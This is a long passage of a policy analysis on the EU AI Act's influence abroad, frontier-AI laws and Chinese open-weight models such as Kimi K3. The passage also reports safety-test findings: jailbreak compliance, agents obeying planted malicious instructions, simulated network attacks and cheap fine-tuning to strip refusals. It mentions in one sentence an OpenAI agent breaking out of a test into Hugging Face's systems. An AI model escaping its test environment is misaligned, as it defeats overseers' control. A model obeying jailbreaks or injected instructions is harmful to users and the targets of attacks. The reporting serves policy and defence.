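The Act's copyright duty could spread beyond the EU through training. It requires a developer to have a policy for respecting publishers who have reserved their rights in machine-readable form. Recital 106 extends this duty to training outside the EU if the developer later sells the model in the EU. If a developer in Virginia left a French newspaper's articles out of its training data for this reason, the model it sold in Texas would also have been trained without them. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*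 (2026) describes the reach of this duty as unsettled despite the recital.

The same source describes a November 2025 ruling against OpenAI, in which a German court held that song lyrics a model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies. OpenAI could respond to such a ruling by blocking the lyrics only for users in Germany.

### What developers changed worldwide

Leading developers now publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) names two places whose rules call for these frameworks. The EU's Code requires signatories to give theirs to the AI Office, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish theirs and to cover models they use only internally.

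Companies were publishing these frameworks before the EU's AI Act entered into force. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies also promised to publish frameworks. California's law, in effect since January 2026, would require a large American developer to publish one even if it left Europe altogether. Most likely, the EU and California both turned an existing company practice into law.

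A worldwide change that only the EU's rules call for would be better evidence of European influence. The EU's rules cover the risk of harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out and soon after Google signed it. The timing suggests the Code had some influence, though Google DeepMind presented the change as a product of its own research.

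In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework. It has since signed the Code, so it has to assess manipulation for Europe. If it files that assessment with the AI Office and changes nothing else, the Code will have little effect on its customers outside Europe.

The Code may also make outside testing more regular. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that signatories must have independent evaluators test their models, including after release, at least if they can find qualified ones. Several leading developers already used outside testers, but they could choose when to use them and what to show them. If a developer gives a European evaluator proper access, the results are useful in every country where the same model is available.

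A law can make a practice harder to abandon even when a company already follows it. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one developer's racing could weaken another's safeguards. The AI Act has no such exception, but developers judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which gives them some room to lower their standards without saying so.

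Developers have been much slower to publish the summaries of training data that the Act requires for new models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that had found only five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many of those developers had released updated models since the rule began to apply. The AI Office did not yet have the power to fine them. If companies published these summaries to comply in Europe, readers everywhere could see them, so the rule would easily have effects outside the EU.

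Some people see wider signs of a Brussels effect. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, draws on a Thomson Reuters Foundation dataset of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, most commonly in the United States.

The dataset shows that foreign companies pay attention to the Act, but an American company with European customers would have to mention it even if it did nothing differently at home. In *EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf distinguishes obeying EU law where it applies from the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies extend EU rules to customers outside Europe. The disclosures don't show how many companies have done this.

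### Products and licences that leave Europe out

Companies have often kept AI products out of Europe for a time. If the AI Act were the reason, this would be evidence against the prediction that the EU's safety floor will spread to other countries.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
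| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Unclear |

All four products reached Europe before the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied. Google and Meta had to deal with Ireland's privacy regulator, and Apple blamed the EU's digital competition rules. These cases still show that launching late in Europe is practical even for very large companies. A developer could respond to a testing duty the same way, as in the last row of the earlier example.

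Some developers of downloadable models have used licences to exclude Europeans. Meta's licences don't allow people who live in the EU, or companies based there, to use the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models that can process images. This excludes them from all of Llama 4, because every model in that family can process images. Europeans may still use products that others have built on these models. A start-up in Lyon therefore can't build on Llama 4, but a competitor in Boston can build on it and sell the product in Lyon.

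Meta's dispute with European regulators over using people's posts and photographs for training explains this exclusion better than the Act's safety duties do. Meta probably wasn't trying to escape those duties, because it let Europeans use the largest text-only model in the Llama 3.1 family, which it had trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the Act's threshold for systemic risk. If it had been, it would have had at least as much reason to withhold that model.

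The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from its licences for several Hunyuan models. South Korea now has an AI law with duties on developers, but the United Kingdom does not, so AI laws can't be the whole reason either. All three places have strict privacy laws. Whatever the motive, a clear exclusion takes only a paragraph in a licence and could help a developer argue that it never placed its model on the European market.

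The best-documented cases of market splitting mostly involve privacy and competition law, and the best-documented safety practices predate the Act. There is not yet a clear case of a frontier developer making a less safe version of a model for customers outside Europe, or of one making its models safer worldwide purely because the EU required it, although Google DeepMind's change on manipulation comes close to the latter.

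### Which governments have copied the Act

Several governments have borrowed the Act's vocabulary, but hardly any have adopted its duties on model developers. Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance and strategies of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, as they stood in July 2026. They looked for rules on assessing systemic risk, testing models, banning dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

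| Country | What it has done | Binding duties on developers of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed a framework law in December 2024, in force since January 2026 | Yes, to assess and manage risks |
| Peru | Passed AI laws that resemble the EU's | No |
| Japan | Passed a law to promote AI in 2025 | No, only voluntary guidance |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024, not yet law | Only in the bill |
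| Chile, Kenya and Nigeria | Drafted bills | Only in the bills |
| Canada | Drafted a bill, which lapsed in January 2025 | No |
| South Africa | Withdrew a draft national policy in April 2026 | No |
| Switzerland | Decided against copying the Act | No |

Vietnam and Kazakhstan also passed AI laws in late 2025 but were outside the sample, so a worldwide count would be somewhat higher. Norway is adopting the Act itself, according to Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA. But Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and routinely adopts much of the EU's market law, so its decision is weak evidence of the Act's influence on countries without such ties to the EU.

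South Korea has come closest to copying the EU rules. Its law applies to AI businesses across the economy, and Schwab and colleagues found that only South Korea and the EU make a duty depend on a property of the model. But the Korean law doesn't name any catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control. Bologa points out that it also leaves out the EU's heavy inspections before launch, and that its maximum fine is ₩30 million, or about €21,000. That is negligible for a company that spends billions on computing power, whereas the EU's maximum fine for a model developer is at least €15 million.

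None of the jurisdictions surveyed outside the EU legally requires model developers to test their models. These governments mostly regulate the companies that use or sell AI locally, which their existing agencies already supervise. Brazil has some binding rules on AI, but they apply to courts that use it and to people who distribute synthetic election material.

That choice makes sense for a country with no frontier developer of its own. If Chile required Anthropic to test its models for biological weapons risks, Chile's main threat would be to bar the company from a small market, and it would need experts to check the results. Chile would also gain little if Anthropic had already done the tests for Europe. A copy of the EU law could still matter if European enforcement weakened, or if many countries acted together.

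Siegmann and Anderljung were therefore partly right about governments. Several countries drafted laws based on the EU's, but far fewer passed them. China, which they had expected to borrow more than the United States would, has kept to its own rules on content. California's law comes closest to the EU's duties for frontier AI, although it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and classifies harms differently. It also explicitly covers internal use, while lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's rules do.

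### Problems with copying the Act

A faithful copy of the Act might also spread its faults. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that the EU has tried to protect people's rights with a method meant for dangerous products. Product safety law usually measures a risk as

risk = likelihood of harm × severity of harm

This works reasonably well for a lift that might fall, but badly for small harms that add up. If a hiring tool gives two million applicants slightly unfair scores, each applicant loses only a little, but one group of people may end up shut out of a profession. Developers also usually judge their own compliance, and private standards bodies write the technical details with little public involvement.

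Other countries could in principle correct these faults when they copy the Act, or governments could correct them together by treaty. Almada and Radu worry about the treaty route because the EU was pushing for the Council of Europe's convention on AI to follow the Act's approach. If the EU succeeded, the convention would be less able to fill the Act's gaps.

They wrote mainly about human rights, but the same concern applies to catastrophic risk. The likelihood of losing control of an AI system is very hard to estimate, so multiplying it by the severity gives an unreliable number. A country that copied the Act's focus on products entering the market would also copy its uncertainty about models that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Governments may also copy the general scheme but leave out the parts a safety floor needs most, as Korea did when it omitted catastrophic risks.

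The political scientist Ben Crum doubts that the Brussels effect is the right way to think about AI law. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) instead proposes "experimentalist governance", in which independent governments face a problem that none of them understands well. Each tries its own rules, watches what happens elsewhere and copies what seems to work. Under this account, the EU learns from other governments as much as they learn from it.

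Crum gives three reasons why AI differs from the internet services that earlier EU rules covered. The risks are much less certain, so no government can know the right rules in advance. Companies have more to gain from regulation because it can help customers trust their products. And the market may not become concentrated in a few large companies, which would weaken the EU's influence over it.

Korea's selective borrowing fits Crum's account better than Bradford's. The EU could also take ideas on internal use from California's law. But Crum's account is hard to disprove, since governments that copy, adapt or ignore the Act could all be said to be experimenting. It would have more support if governments published the results of their rules and then revised the rules in response. There is little evidence of this yet, partly because many of the rules are new.

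### Why the EU postponed its own rules

The EU delayed a large part of the Act while others were deciding whether to copy it. It did so through the AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring tools now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned. High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. Agence Europe reported that the European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

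This seems to support the prediction that foreign rivalry lowers a safety floor, and some of the pressure did come from abroad. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hit American companies (Euronews, 2025). That November, The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times story, quoted a senior EU official as saying that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about changes to the Act. It also reported that officials were wary of provoking the White House into starting a trade war or cutting off weapons and intelligence for Ukraine.

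The European Commission denied that Washington was dictating its policy. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the concerns came from industry and EU governments, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). The Commission would have been unlikely to admit to giving in, but the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*.

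The official reason was that the EU wasn't ready. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, which European standards bodies had to write first. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested the standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and its extension to August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard. Recital 2 of the Omnibus, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, adds that EU countries were late in setting up the authorities and testing arrangements they needed.

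The EU's choice of which duties to postpone is better evidence of its motives than anyone's stated reasons. It postponed the high-risk duties, which fall much more heavily on European manufacturers, banks and employers, whose governments had a vote on the law. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, and the AI Office gained its power to enforce them on schedule. American companies make most of the leading general-purpose models, so Washington would probably have postponed those duties first if it had been able to choose. They would also have been the obvious ones to drop if European politicians had feared falling behind in the race to build the most capable AI.

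Missing standards are also only part of the explanation. The Commission hasn't even requested standards for general-purpose models, yet it kept the duties for those models in force. It could do so because the Code of Practice already gave developers a detailed way to comply, while makers of high-risk systems had nothing similar.

The EU most likely chose a delay because it was unprepared and European industry wanted relief, with American pressure making a delay more attractive. Foreign competition also mattered, though in a broader sense than the race between frontier developers. In its announcement, the Council promised a more competitive Europe and traced the reform to reports on the weakness of the EU economy. A factory owner in Stuttgart, for example, may worry about Chinese factories that use AI more freely but not care who trains the largest model.

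The Omnibus also strengthened the Act in places. It bans systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, a response to a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. It also clarifies the AI Office's authority over systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company, such as a developer's own chatbot. Tech companies may have welcomed that change, since one regulator is easier to deal with than 27. But a government trying to appease Washington would probably not have added a ban prompted by an American product.

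The Omnibus did weaken the rules for general-purpose models in one way. Schwab and colleagues note that it removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. The Commission had never used this power on the general-purpose Code, but the power could have helped officials hold non-signatories, such as Meta and the big Chinese developers, to the same detailed commitments as signatories.

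The delay may extend beyond 2027. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus bought time but made mostly cosmetic changes. If Raposo is right, companies will raise the same objections as the new dates approach. A second postponement would give governments in Brazil or Chile a good reason to leave their own high-risk rules in draft.

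## Chinese open-weight models in countries with safety floors

A regulator can order a company to stop selling access to a model, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using, changing and sharing it after its developer stops supplying it. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Western regulators also have little power over their developers.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how quickly a country can lose the chance to stop such a model. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only on its own servers. Three days later it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing power, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. On 27 July it published the weights on Hugging Face, an American company's site where developers share models. The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*),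 which a gigabit internet connection can copy in about three and a half hours.

For the eleven days before the weights came out on 27 July, Moonshot could have withdrawn K3 by switching off its own service. The British and American testing institutes published their findings on K3's hacking abilities on 23 July, but they only test models and can't order a Chinese company to hold one back. The EU's AI Office gained its power to restrict models on 2 August, when the weights had already been out for six days.

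### Who owes what between Beijing and the user

Suppose a start-up in Lyon wants to build a product on K3. It finds the model on Hugging Face and pays a cloud company to run it.

| Who | Main duties in the EU | What a European regulator could order |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, the developer | The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, less any exemption | Reduce a risk, withdraw the model, pay a fine |
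| Hugging Face, the model-sharing site | Deal with reports of illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms | Take down the page |
| The cloud host | Almost none under the AI Act if it offers only the bare model | Very little directly |
| The start-up | Rules on its finished product, and model duties if it retrains K3 heavily | Correct or withdraw the product |

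The Commission's guidelines treat whoever uploads a model to a site like Hugging Face as its provider, so the site doesn't have to test what it stores. Officials might argue that the weights of a model that breaks the AI Act are illegal content under the Digital Services Act, which defines the term very broadly, but this argument is untested.

The cloud host matters more than its few duties suggest, because most companies will rent the hardware to run K3. The model needs more than 1.5 terabytes of fast memory just to hold its parameters, which means at least a large server full of the most expensive AI chips. But the AI Act's duties on distributors apply to finished AI systems, not models, so they don't cover a host that sits between Moonshot and the start-up and sells only access to K3.

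The host also could not easily complete the paperwork for Moonshot. NVIDIA, the American chip company, includes K3 in its model catalogue but lists the size of the training data and how it was collected as "Undisclosed", because Moonshot's own description omits them.

In the United States, Congress has not given any of the four a duty to test K3.

### What the EU's open-source exemption removes

The AI Act exempts some developers of open models from some of its obligations. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

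| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for officials | Exempt | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Not required | Applies |

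A model's licence can determine whether it qualifies for the exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer may require credit, but it loses the exemption if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to get separate permission. The licence for Moonshot's earlier model K2 asked only that very large products display the name "Kimi K2". Willison noted that Moonshot changed the terms for K3, although *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) still described them as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence.

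If K3 has systemic risk, the licence makes no difference. Whether it does can be estimated from K2, which used 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula from the guidelines gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, under a third of the EU's threshold. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it uses the same share of them at a time and trained on twice as many tokens, the total is

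6 × (9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

The share and the number of tokens are assumptions, but they suggest that K3 is over the European line. Moonshot would then owe every duty in the right-hand column and would also have to protect the model against theft.

Two of the safety floor's duties suit open-weight models poorly. Protecting the weights against theft is pointless once the developer has published them, and reporting incidents is hard when the developer can't see how people use the copies. Testing before publication still makes sense, and it matters more for an open model than for a closed one because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards.

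### When a company that changes K3 becomes responsible for it

A company that modifies K3 has to know how much computation went into the original to apply the one-third rule for becoming a provider. Moonshot hasn't made that easy for European start-ups to work out. If a company can't work it out, the guidelines set a default threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

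It takes far less than that to make a model dangerous. Suppose someone retrains K3 on 100 million tokens of examples in which it complies with harmful requests. That takes

6 × (9 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

or about one sixty-thousandth of the default. Whoever did it would not become the provider, although they might well have removed most of the safety training. The guidelines call the one-third rule indicative, so the Commission could take a stricter view of a case like this.

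Large companies sometimes cross the threshold. In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and said that only about a quarter of the total computation had gone into the original. Cursor's own share was therefore about three times Moonshot's, or about nine times what the guidelines require. If a company like that sells in Europe, the AI Office can deal with an American provider that has offices, customers and money. The rule works well for businesses that do this much further training, but hardly at all for someone who only wants to remove a few refusals, because that takes far less computation.

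### Whether American laws cover a developer in Beijing

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to any person who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it makes no exception for foreigners. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, applied to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so the act could cover a model trained in Beijing if New Yorkers used it. Illinois has a similar law. All three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and none requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

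State law can therefore cover a Chinese company in principle, but by the estimate above, K3 reached only about a sixth of the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To reach it with the same training data, K3 would have to use more than 500 billion parameters at a time, or nearly a fifth of its total, whereas K2 used about 3 percent of its own. Most likely, Europe's rules for the riskiest models apply to K3 and California's don't.

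If Moonshot did train a model above the threshold, a state would still have to persuade a court that it had authority over the company, and then collect the fine. Both would be easier if Moonshot had paying customers or assets in that state.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further and cover any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. In American law, foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. Moonshot offers K3 to Americans, so it would probably meet that part of the definition, while a company that served only Chinese customers probably wouldn't.

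The July text has two features that favour foreign developers, probably by accident. Only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework and undergo audits, and the bill counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce", so salaries and electricity that Moonshot pays for inside China might not count. The official in charge could also raise the thresholds but not lower them, even to include a Chinese developer that reached a dangerous ability with less computation, perhaps through distillation. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a smaller model.

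Revenue tests can have the same effect. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares the state laws with another federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The state laws apply their revenue test only to "large" frontier developers, while the draft applies a $50 million test to all frontier developers. The draft would therefore leave out a company that gave its model away and earned little from it.

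### Powers to block a model

By December 2026 there were three serious federal bills on frontier AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Power to block | Difficulty with a developer in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations | Emergency orders | The developer may ignore the order |
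| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can stop a release | The evaluators would need China's permission to enter |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | No release without approval | The developer can publish from a server abroad |

FRONTIER's emergency power is the best documented. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a developer's work on a model, its release or its internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. Trahan revised the bill in November, but the July summary shows how such a power might work.

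An order on 23 July could have barred Moonshot from publishing K3's weights, but by 28 July it could only have required Moonshot to stop distributing them. The power applies to "frontier developers". An ordinary cloud host that has never trained a frontier model isn't one, so the later order wouldn't clearly have stopped the host from running its copy. K3 also wouldn't count as a frontier model if it was under the threshold.

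SAFE AI has advanced less in Congress but would do more. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office announced its outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). According to the announcement, the bill would create emergency authority over dangerous models and let states set stricter rules. The announcement doesn't mention foreign developers. The Targeted News Service reported that Senator Adam Schiff announced MONITOR on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues compare all three bills but don't discuss foreign developers either.

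This omission matters most for SAFE AI because of how much the bill would require of American companies. Under the bill, the government could limit how fast developers' models improve, or how much computing power and other inputs they put into research. If such limits applied to OpenAI and Anthropic but not Moonshot, they would be much more likely than a testing requirement to end the United States' lead. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to take effect, which is longer than most estimates of that lead.

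In September, senators were discussing a separate draft bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that a deal on the draft was a long way off.

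The White House has moved faster than Congress. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, gave "frontier developers" until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues, who reported the deadline, don't say whether the term includes foreign companies. Even if it does, the task force would need something to threaten them with. American developers have good reason to stay on good terms with the White House, but Moonshot, which a White House official has already accused of breaking export controls, has much less to lose by defying it.

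### What safety tests have found

Chinese open models have generally been less capable than American ones but easier to misuse. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

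CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a newer model from the Beijing company Zhipu, refused fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did and would help write programs that exploit security flaws. But it seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open models. Both CAISI and China's own safety framework warn that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards.

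K3 attempted every attack the testers asked for. UK AISI and CAISI gave it ten tries at breaking into their simulated company network, which has about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours to break into. K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 of the attack on average, six steps fewer than K3.

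With only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But an attacker with a private copy can keep trying, and if each attempt has a 10 percent chance, seven attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. A real company should be harder to break into than the simulated network, which had no defenders and set off no alarms.

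For this comparison, the testers measured the American models' full capabilities by switching off their outer safeguards, which the public can't do. A criminal would be choosing between a stronger model that often refuses and may get them reported and a weaker one that complies. K3 can therefore add to the danger even though American models are better at hacking.

### How much Americans and Europeans use Chinese models

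Nobody has a good count of how much Chinese open-weight models are used in countries with safety floors. In late 2025, OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many models, published an analysis with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It found that Chinese open models had handled about 13 percent of the text passing through the service in an average week over the previous year, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by almost 1,000 percent since January of that year.

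These figures cover the whole world and mostly count developers who like to try new models. OpenRouter's numbers leave out a bank that runs K3 on its own machines, and download counts include models that were never opened. Still, some well-known American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent because it was good, fast and cheap. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that by July 2026 foreign adoption of Chinese open models was wide enough to worry Washington.

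Chesky's reasons were quality and price, and the United States had no federal safety floor for customers to escape, so this was not leakage. A floor could add to the trend if it made American models more expensive or delayed their release, but testing costs are tiny compared with the price difference between a free model and a paid one. Banning the free model would affect domestic competition more than the floor would.

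### Bans, removals and duties on hosts

Officials in several countries have already acted against Chinese AI, with tools that reach different parts of the chain.

| Remedy | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from app stores | New users of the developer's own app | The website, people who already have the app, and the weights |
| Ban on government use | Public bodies, and perhaps their contractors | Everyone else |
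| Removal from model-sharing sites | The easiest place to download | Other sites, and copies people already have |
| Duties on cloud hosts | Most companies that can't run a huge model themselves | Foreign hosts and private servers |
| Duties on companies that build products | Businesses with a name and customers | Criminals and private users |

App removals can change how a Chinese developer behaves. South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app removed from app stores in February 2025, and downloads resumed in April after the company revised its privacy practices. This market-access condition worked as intended, but it only required DeepSeek to change how it handled Korean users' data. The weights of its models remained available for download in Korea throughout.

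Governments can easily enforce bans on government use because they are giving orders to their own staff. Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and a federal order in October 2026 applied to Chinese AI at civilian agencies. Such bans protect official secrets, but they put pressure on Chinese developers only if those developers hoped for government customers, and they do nothing about hackers in other countries.

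A broader American ban could follow the model of the one on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned new US sales of Kaspersky's products and later banned updates, but people who already had the software could legally keep using it. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban would eventually have worked on existing copies too. K3 needs no updates, so a copy made in July 2026 will do the same things in 2030, although better models may have made it uninteresting by then.

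Duties on hosts look more promising than any of these. A government could require a host to run only models that have passed certain tests, identify its large customers, and watch for signs of an attack. As open models get bigger, fewer people can run them at home, so such a duty would cover more of their use. But people can distil or compress a large model into a smaller, somewhat less capable one that runs on cheaper machines.

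A duty on hosts might also persuade Chinese developers to do the tests, because they would otherwise lose American and European hosts. How much they would care depends on how much they earn from those hosts. If a host in Virginia runs K3 without paying Moonshot and then stops, Moonshot loses influence but no revenue.

None of these remedies recalls the weights. Moonshot has no list of who downloaded them and can't switch off copies remotely. A user can rename the model, retrain it slightly or merge it with another, and a host may then not recognise it. A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability from spreading has to act before the weights are published, and only China's government can easily make Moonshot wait. China's draft rules on exporting AI that can write malicious code are a step toward that kind of control.

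### Safety work that stays in the weights

In October 2026 Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot did this partly by cutting hacking data before it released the weights.

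This change goes wherever the weights go, unlike a filter on Moonshot's servers. It is also harder to undo than refusal training, because the user has to teach the model something it never learned. It can't remove all hacking ability from a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs, because those tasks require much of the same knowledge.

It is unclear why Moonshot made the change. The change came three months after the British and American institutes published their tests, and two and a half months after the AI Office got its powers. Beijing published its draft export rules only about a week before the announcement, too late to have affected how Moonshot trained the model unless the company had early warning. Moonshot may also have been worried about hacking, or about a ban in its foreign markets. At least one unbound developer made a model safer for everybody while Western governments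 were paying attention to it, but no Western law can be shown to have required the change.

### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights can argue that publishing them makes independent testing easier. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their evaluations on K3 in July because of the way Moonshot was hosting it. Once a developer has published the weights, a university or security company in another country can run any test it likes, examine the model's internals, and publish the results without asking permission. Regulators testing a closed model depend on the access its developer gives them.

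Open models also help people defend themselves. When an OpenAI agent broke out of a test in July 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). The commentary argues that an American ban on Chinese models would put American researchers at a disadvantage while everyone else, including attackers, could still use them. It argues that a ban would also endanger AI safety talks between Washington and Beijing.

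Running a Chinese model locally avoids some problems of using a Chinese service. Italy and South Korea acted against DeepSeek's app over personal data. A hospital that runs a DeepSeek model on its own servers sends no data to China, and no developer can raise the price or cut off its access. For a country with no frontier company of its own, that independence may matter more than having a model that is a few months more advanced.

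Some of the opposition comes from competitors. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has an obvious interest in the matter. Moonshot also has an interest in openness, because it couldn't serve all the customers who wanted K3, and publishing the weights let other companies serve the rest.

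These arguments are convincing for models like K3, which can occasionally attack a small, badly defended network. They are weaker for a model that could reliably help somebody make a biological weapon. Outside researchers might find the flaw within a week of publication, but thousands of people could have copies by then. Defenders can patch software once they know about a hole in it, but they can't protect a population against a new disease as quickly. A sensible floor would therefore exempt most open models and require tests of the most capable ones for a few specific dangers before their weights are published. American and European regulators could require that of Meta or Mistral now. To require it of Moonshot, they would need either control over a market it can't afford to lose or an agreement with Beijing.

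## What car, privacy and carbon rules did to foreign competitors

Carmakers, websites and steel mills have faced strict rules in one large market and weaker rules elsewhere. Economists have since measured how these companies responded. The effects abroad ranged from one that was large and lasting to one that mostly disappeared within six months.

### Cars built for the strictest market

Los Angeles had such bad smog in the 1960s that Congress let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. In *Trading up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" to describe how strict rules in a big, rich market can raise standards elsewhere.

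Foreign carmakers had to meet California's limits on every car they sold there, wherever they built it. More new cars are sold in California than in most countries, so few large companies wanted to leave. The research group ICCT (2017) points out that a rule on the cars sold in a market raises costs equally for all producers, so a carmaker gains nothing by moving its factories.

Congress let other American states adopt California's limits or keep the federal ones, but not write their own. New York and Massachusetts were among those that chose California's. They had smog too, and could get cleaner air by requiring cars that carmakers already built.

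Some companies lobbied for stricter rules at home. West German makers already fitted catalytic converters to cars they exported to the US, and in the 1980s they were more willing to accept strict European limits than French and Italian makers, which sold few cars in the US. Similarly, *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to countries with strict limits tended to have stricter limits themselves. This is only a correlation, but it fits the prediction that a floor spreads through trade.

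For years carmakers sold many models in a California version and a "49-state" version, because they could fit different exhaust equipment to the same car.

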